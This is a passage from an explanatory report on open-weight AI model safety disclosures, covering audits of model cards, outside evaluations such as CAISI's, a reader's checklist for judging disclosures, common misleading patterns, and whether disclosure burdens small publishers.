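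Anyone who fine-tunes Example-30B creates a model that the original tests don't cover. Chae and colleagues' template includes a notice that the safety results apply only to that release, and that people who alter or redistribute the model must update or replace the card. This is useful advice for a careful deployer, but common open-source licences don't require anyone to follow it. Chae and colleagues propose a licence that treats the model card like a copyright notice, which people have to keep when they pass on the software. That could help keep the disclosure with the model, although someone who removes safeguards for criminal purposes would probably ignore the licence.

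### Why a correction can't recall a download

Example Labs can correct its document and replace the file on its download page in minutes, but it can't update or switch off the copies people already have, because those copies run without contacting the publisher.

Even deployers who want to follow a correction may not realise that it applies to them. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several countries. By March, a company might be using a compressed, fine-tuned version of Example-30B under another name, from a supplier that never mentioned the original. Listing known modified versions in each correction would help some of these companies see that it covers their model.

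A correction is still worth publishing because hosting platforms can put a warning on the model or stop offering it, deployers can restrict its tools, and network defenders can prepare for more capable attacks. But a criminal who saved the weights in January can still run the model with the new agent software and get the performance that scored 45%. The original release decision therefore has to allow for improvements like this one. Example Labs can partly do this by testing the model with better software and specialist training before it publishes the weights.

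## Checking a disclosure that has been published

Few real publishers document their models as fully as the fictional Example Labs, so someone judging a real disclosure will usually find gaps and have to work out what the gaps mean.

### What two audits and an index found

Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports and model cards of ten widely used open-weight models for five kinds of safeguard. They considered organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October that year, and chose the most downloaded model from each.

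| Safeguard | Model families that mention it, out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Safety-related selection or filtering of training data | Six: Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4 |
| Tampering tests | One: gpt-oss |
| Tamper-resistant training | None |
| Staged release | None |
| Provenance (ways to trace a model's origins and altered copies) | None |

The six accounts of data selection differ greatly in detail. Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences, while IBM wrote a whole section. Some publishers described data for later safety tuning rather than filtering before pretraining, although such filtering is more likely to withstand fine-tuning. The researchers also checked six image and video models, most of which are common tools for making deepfakes. Only the documents for FLUX and Wan mentioned safety-related data selection, and none mentioned the other four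 safeguards.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a publisher did nothing. They recorded how much each publisher wrote, not whether its safeguards worked, and they left out guard models. They suggest that publishers may be not using these techniques, using them without writing about them, or waiting for methods that work. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, since attackers keep defeating the known defences. It is much less convincing for tampering tests, because researchers have been removing safeguards by fine-tuning since at least 2023.

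The later audit by Chae and colleagues, from January 2026, covered far more models in less depth. Of the 500 model cards they looked for, 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. The amount of safety documentation depended largely on the publisher. Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than Alibaba did for Qwen.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their models. The average score fell by 17 points to 41, partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The five companies that release open weights still scored higher on average than the eight that don't.

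IBM came first in the transparency index with a score of 95. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the scored model as Granite 3.3. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests for that model. The index measures openness on many subjects, including training data and how people use a model, so a company can score very well without disclosing what an altered copy could do.

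### What publishers disclosed in 2026

These three studies mostly cover models that the developers have since replaced, so they can't show what DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral disclose about their newest models. The index scored DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Mistral Medium 3, and none of the studies covers Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Some of the public evidence about those models comes from other organisations. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber ability, and Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* compares its cyber scores with those of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. These results can help a defender, but they aren't disclosures by Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amazon published comparison scores for Mistral Large 4 in coding, science and office work, but these scores don't measure misuse. A reader should look for each publisher's own model card and technical report before concluding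 that the publisher has disclosed nothing.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with 12 other models on 12 tests of ordinary ability. The announcement's safety section, reprinted in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, contains no scores. Amazon writes that Ergo "consistently declines" harmful requests and that specialist firms helped to evaluate its CBRN, cyber, loss-of-control and manipulation risks. It doesn't name the firms, give their findings or mention a copy of Ergo without refusals.

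Amazon refers readers to a service card and an "upcoming" safety report. Those documents may fill the gaps, but people could download the weights before the report came out. Deployers can still use a late report, though outside experts can no longer object before the release.

### How an outside evaluator exposes gaps

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI put the results reported by the developer, Z.ai, next to its own findings on each subject. For cyber capability, agent security and safeguards, it noted that Z.ai had reported none.

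The same layout can reveal doubtful claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software engineering test.

Readers can copy this layout without running any tests by listing the harm domains, filling in what the publisher reported and leaving the rest blank. For GLM-5.3, a reader using Z.ai's model page could fill in the cyber entry but would have to leave biology, chemistry, child safety, agent security and safeguards blank.

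### A procedure for readers

Collecting all the publisher's documents first helps, because the model card may be incomplete. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined disclosures about 26 code-writing models, covering matters such as data sources and emissions. Model cards alone provided no evidence for 55% of the items, and adding technical papers and other documents cut that to 34%. The study didn't cover safety, but the same search is worth making for safety results.

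The reader can then go through six checks in order:

1. Identify the exact model and version. Amazon offers Ergo at three levels of numerical precision, from 626 GB to 2.22 TB, and a score for one may not hold for another. CAISI tested the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai seemed to use in its own service, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. An older version's documents aren't a safe substitute. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) tracks how publishers add, keep and drop information about pretraining from one release to the next.
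2. Find out which condition the publisher tested: the model as released, behind a guard model, after harmless fine-tuning, or after deliberate removal of its safety tuning. The phrase "safeguards off" is ambiguous, because it can refer to outer filters alone, as in CAISI's capability tests of closed models.
3. Check each harm domain separately. Mark it as measured, as untested with a reason, or as missing.
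4. Check the baseline and its date. Look for named models, tested under the same conditions, and a recent date (for cyber, within three months).
5. Separate measured ratings from inferred ones. A measured rating has a test and a score behind it. If the publisher inferred the rating from another model, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer's cyber risk, the reader should ask how the two models differ in that domain.
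6. See who did the testing and what access they had. Testers who could only send prompts can't show what fine-tuning would do. It also matters whether the publisher could veto or edit their findings, since METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of gpt-oss.

A lack of outside criticism is weak evidence in a publisher's favour. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to good-faith researchers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

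Independent testing could also become a condition of use. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended limits on new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that the commission would allow such uses with independently evaluated safeguards. For this to work, the evaluator would have to test the deployer's finished system, because a test of the original download wouldn't cover any fine-tuning or guard model the deployer had added.

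### Common failures

Five failures can make a disclosure look stronger than it is.

| Failure | How it shows | What the reader still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refusal rate offered as a capability result | The score counts refusals or successful jailbreaks, not correct answers or completed tasks | What the model can do once someone removes its refusals |
| One rating for several domains | A single word or number covers "CBRN" or "catastrophic risk" | Which domain produced the rating, and whether the publisher tested the others |
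| Guard-model results credited to the bare model | The test set-up mentions a filter, or describes a "system" or a product instead of the weights | How often the model gives harmful answers without the guard |
| A hosted model's rating carried over to its weights | The rating is older than the open release, or assumes account bans and monitoring | The risk from a copy that nobody monitors |
| A disclaimer in place of a test | The text warns that the model "may" cause harm but gives no test, number or date | Nearly everything |

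Refusal rates are easy to mistake for capability results when the test is named after a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes chemical and biological results for 54 models. Each result is the chance that one jailbreak attempt will succeed. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a closed model, scored 5.7% for chemical misuse, and that score is useful because users can't retrain the model. The same score for an open-weight model, which users can retrain, would not replace a capability result.

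CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 has a similar limit, which CAISI acknowledges. The test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the US models did, which is evidence of weaker safeguards but not of greater skill in biology.

When a publisher announces a hosted service and a downloadable model together, readers may also think the service's protections come with the download. Amazon's announcement describes optional guardrails on Bedrock, its hosting service, a few lines before the section on running Ergo independently. Amazon does distinguish the two, and it gives fair warning that people who host or fine-tune the model are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding it. But without the results of Amazon's own tests, they don't know where to start.

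### Whether disclosure is too great a burden

One objection to demanding more disclosure is that large companies such as Amazon can hire people to fill in forms, while a university group or a start-up may decide not to release its model at all. Chae and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing legal research which found that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, cost a lot to produce, crowd out more useful information and weaken competition.

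They reply that those disclosures were meant for ordinary consumers, whereas people who read model cards have more technical skill. This is only partly convincing, because a small company choosing a chatbot model may have no safety specialist, and a children's charity may have no machine learning engineer. Either could miss the important result in a long document, which is a good reason to put a short table first.

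The other objection is that disclosure rewards paperwork. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation publishes information or meets formal targets that do little to make anyone safer. Their own audit could easily reward this, because it counted safety-related words, and a publisher could raise its count by adding warnings without running any tests. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index is a milder example, because it reflects real openness, but not about tampering. Anyone who ranks disclosures should therefore look at whether they answer the six checks, and give no credit for length.

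Both objections are weaker if the amount of testing depends on what the model can do. Chae and colleagues suggest linking duties to training computation, benchmark performance or scale of deployment. Mougan and colleagues start from the principle of proportionality in EU law. Under this principle, a required test must give real information about the risk (suitability), there must be no less burdensome test that is equally informative (necessity), and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit (balance).

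Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size and how it releases the model. A small publisher of open weights has less money for testing, which can support a lighter burden, but it can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be wrong, which can support a heavier one. They also list open availability among the early signs of risk that could justify a more demanding test.

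A model's capability should usually determine how much its publisher discloses. If a five-person company's model matches the best open models in virology, criminals can do as much harm with it as with a comparable model from Meta. If a university's small translation model clearly fails cheap capability tests in each domain, a page of results is enough. A publisher that has only fine-tuned someone else's model can cite the original disclosure and repeat the tests that its changes could affect.

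This approach still relies heavily on judgement. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, say there is no settled method for weighing what a test would reveal against the burden of running it. A publisher could exploit this by calling any inconvenient test disproportionate. Mougan and colleagues partly guard against this by arguing that testing should continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

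Public bodies could do some of the checking. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, without relying on Z.ai for missing information. But Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet has the infrastructure to test thousands of open-weight models, especially when each test involves fine-tuning.

The burden argument also applies much more to testing than to disclosure. A small publisher may lack the means to run a laboratory trial or a large fine-tuning experiment. But even the smallest publisher can reasonably name the version, the condition tested and the domains left untested, since this takes an afternoon.
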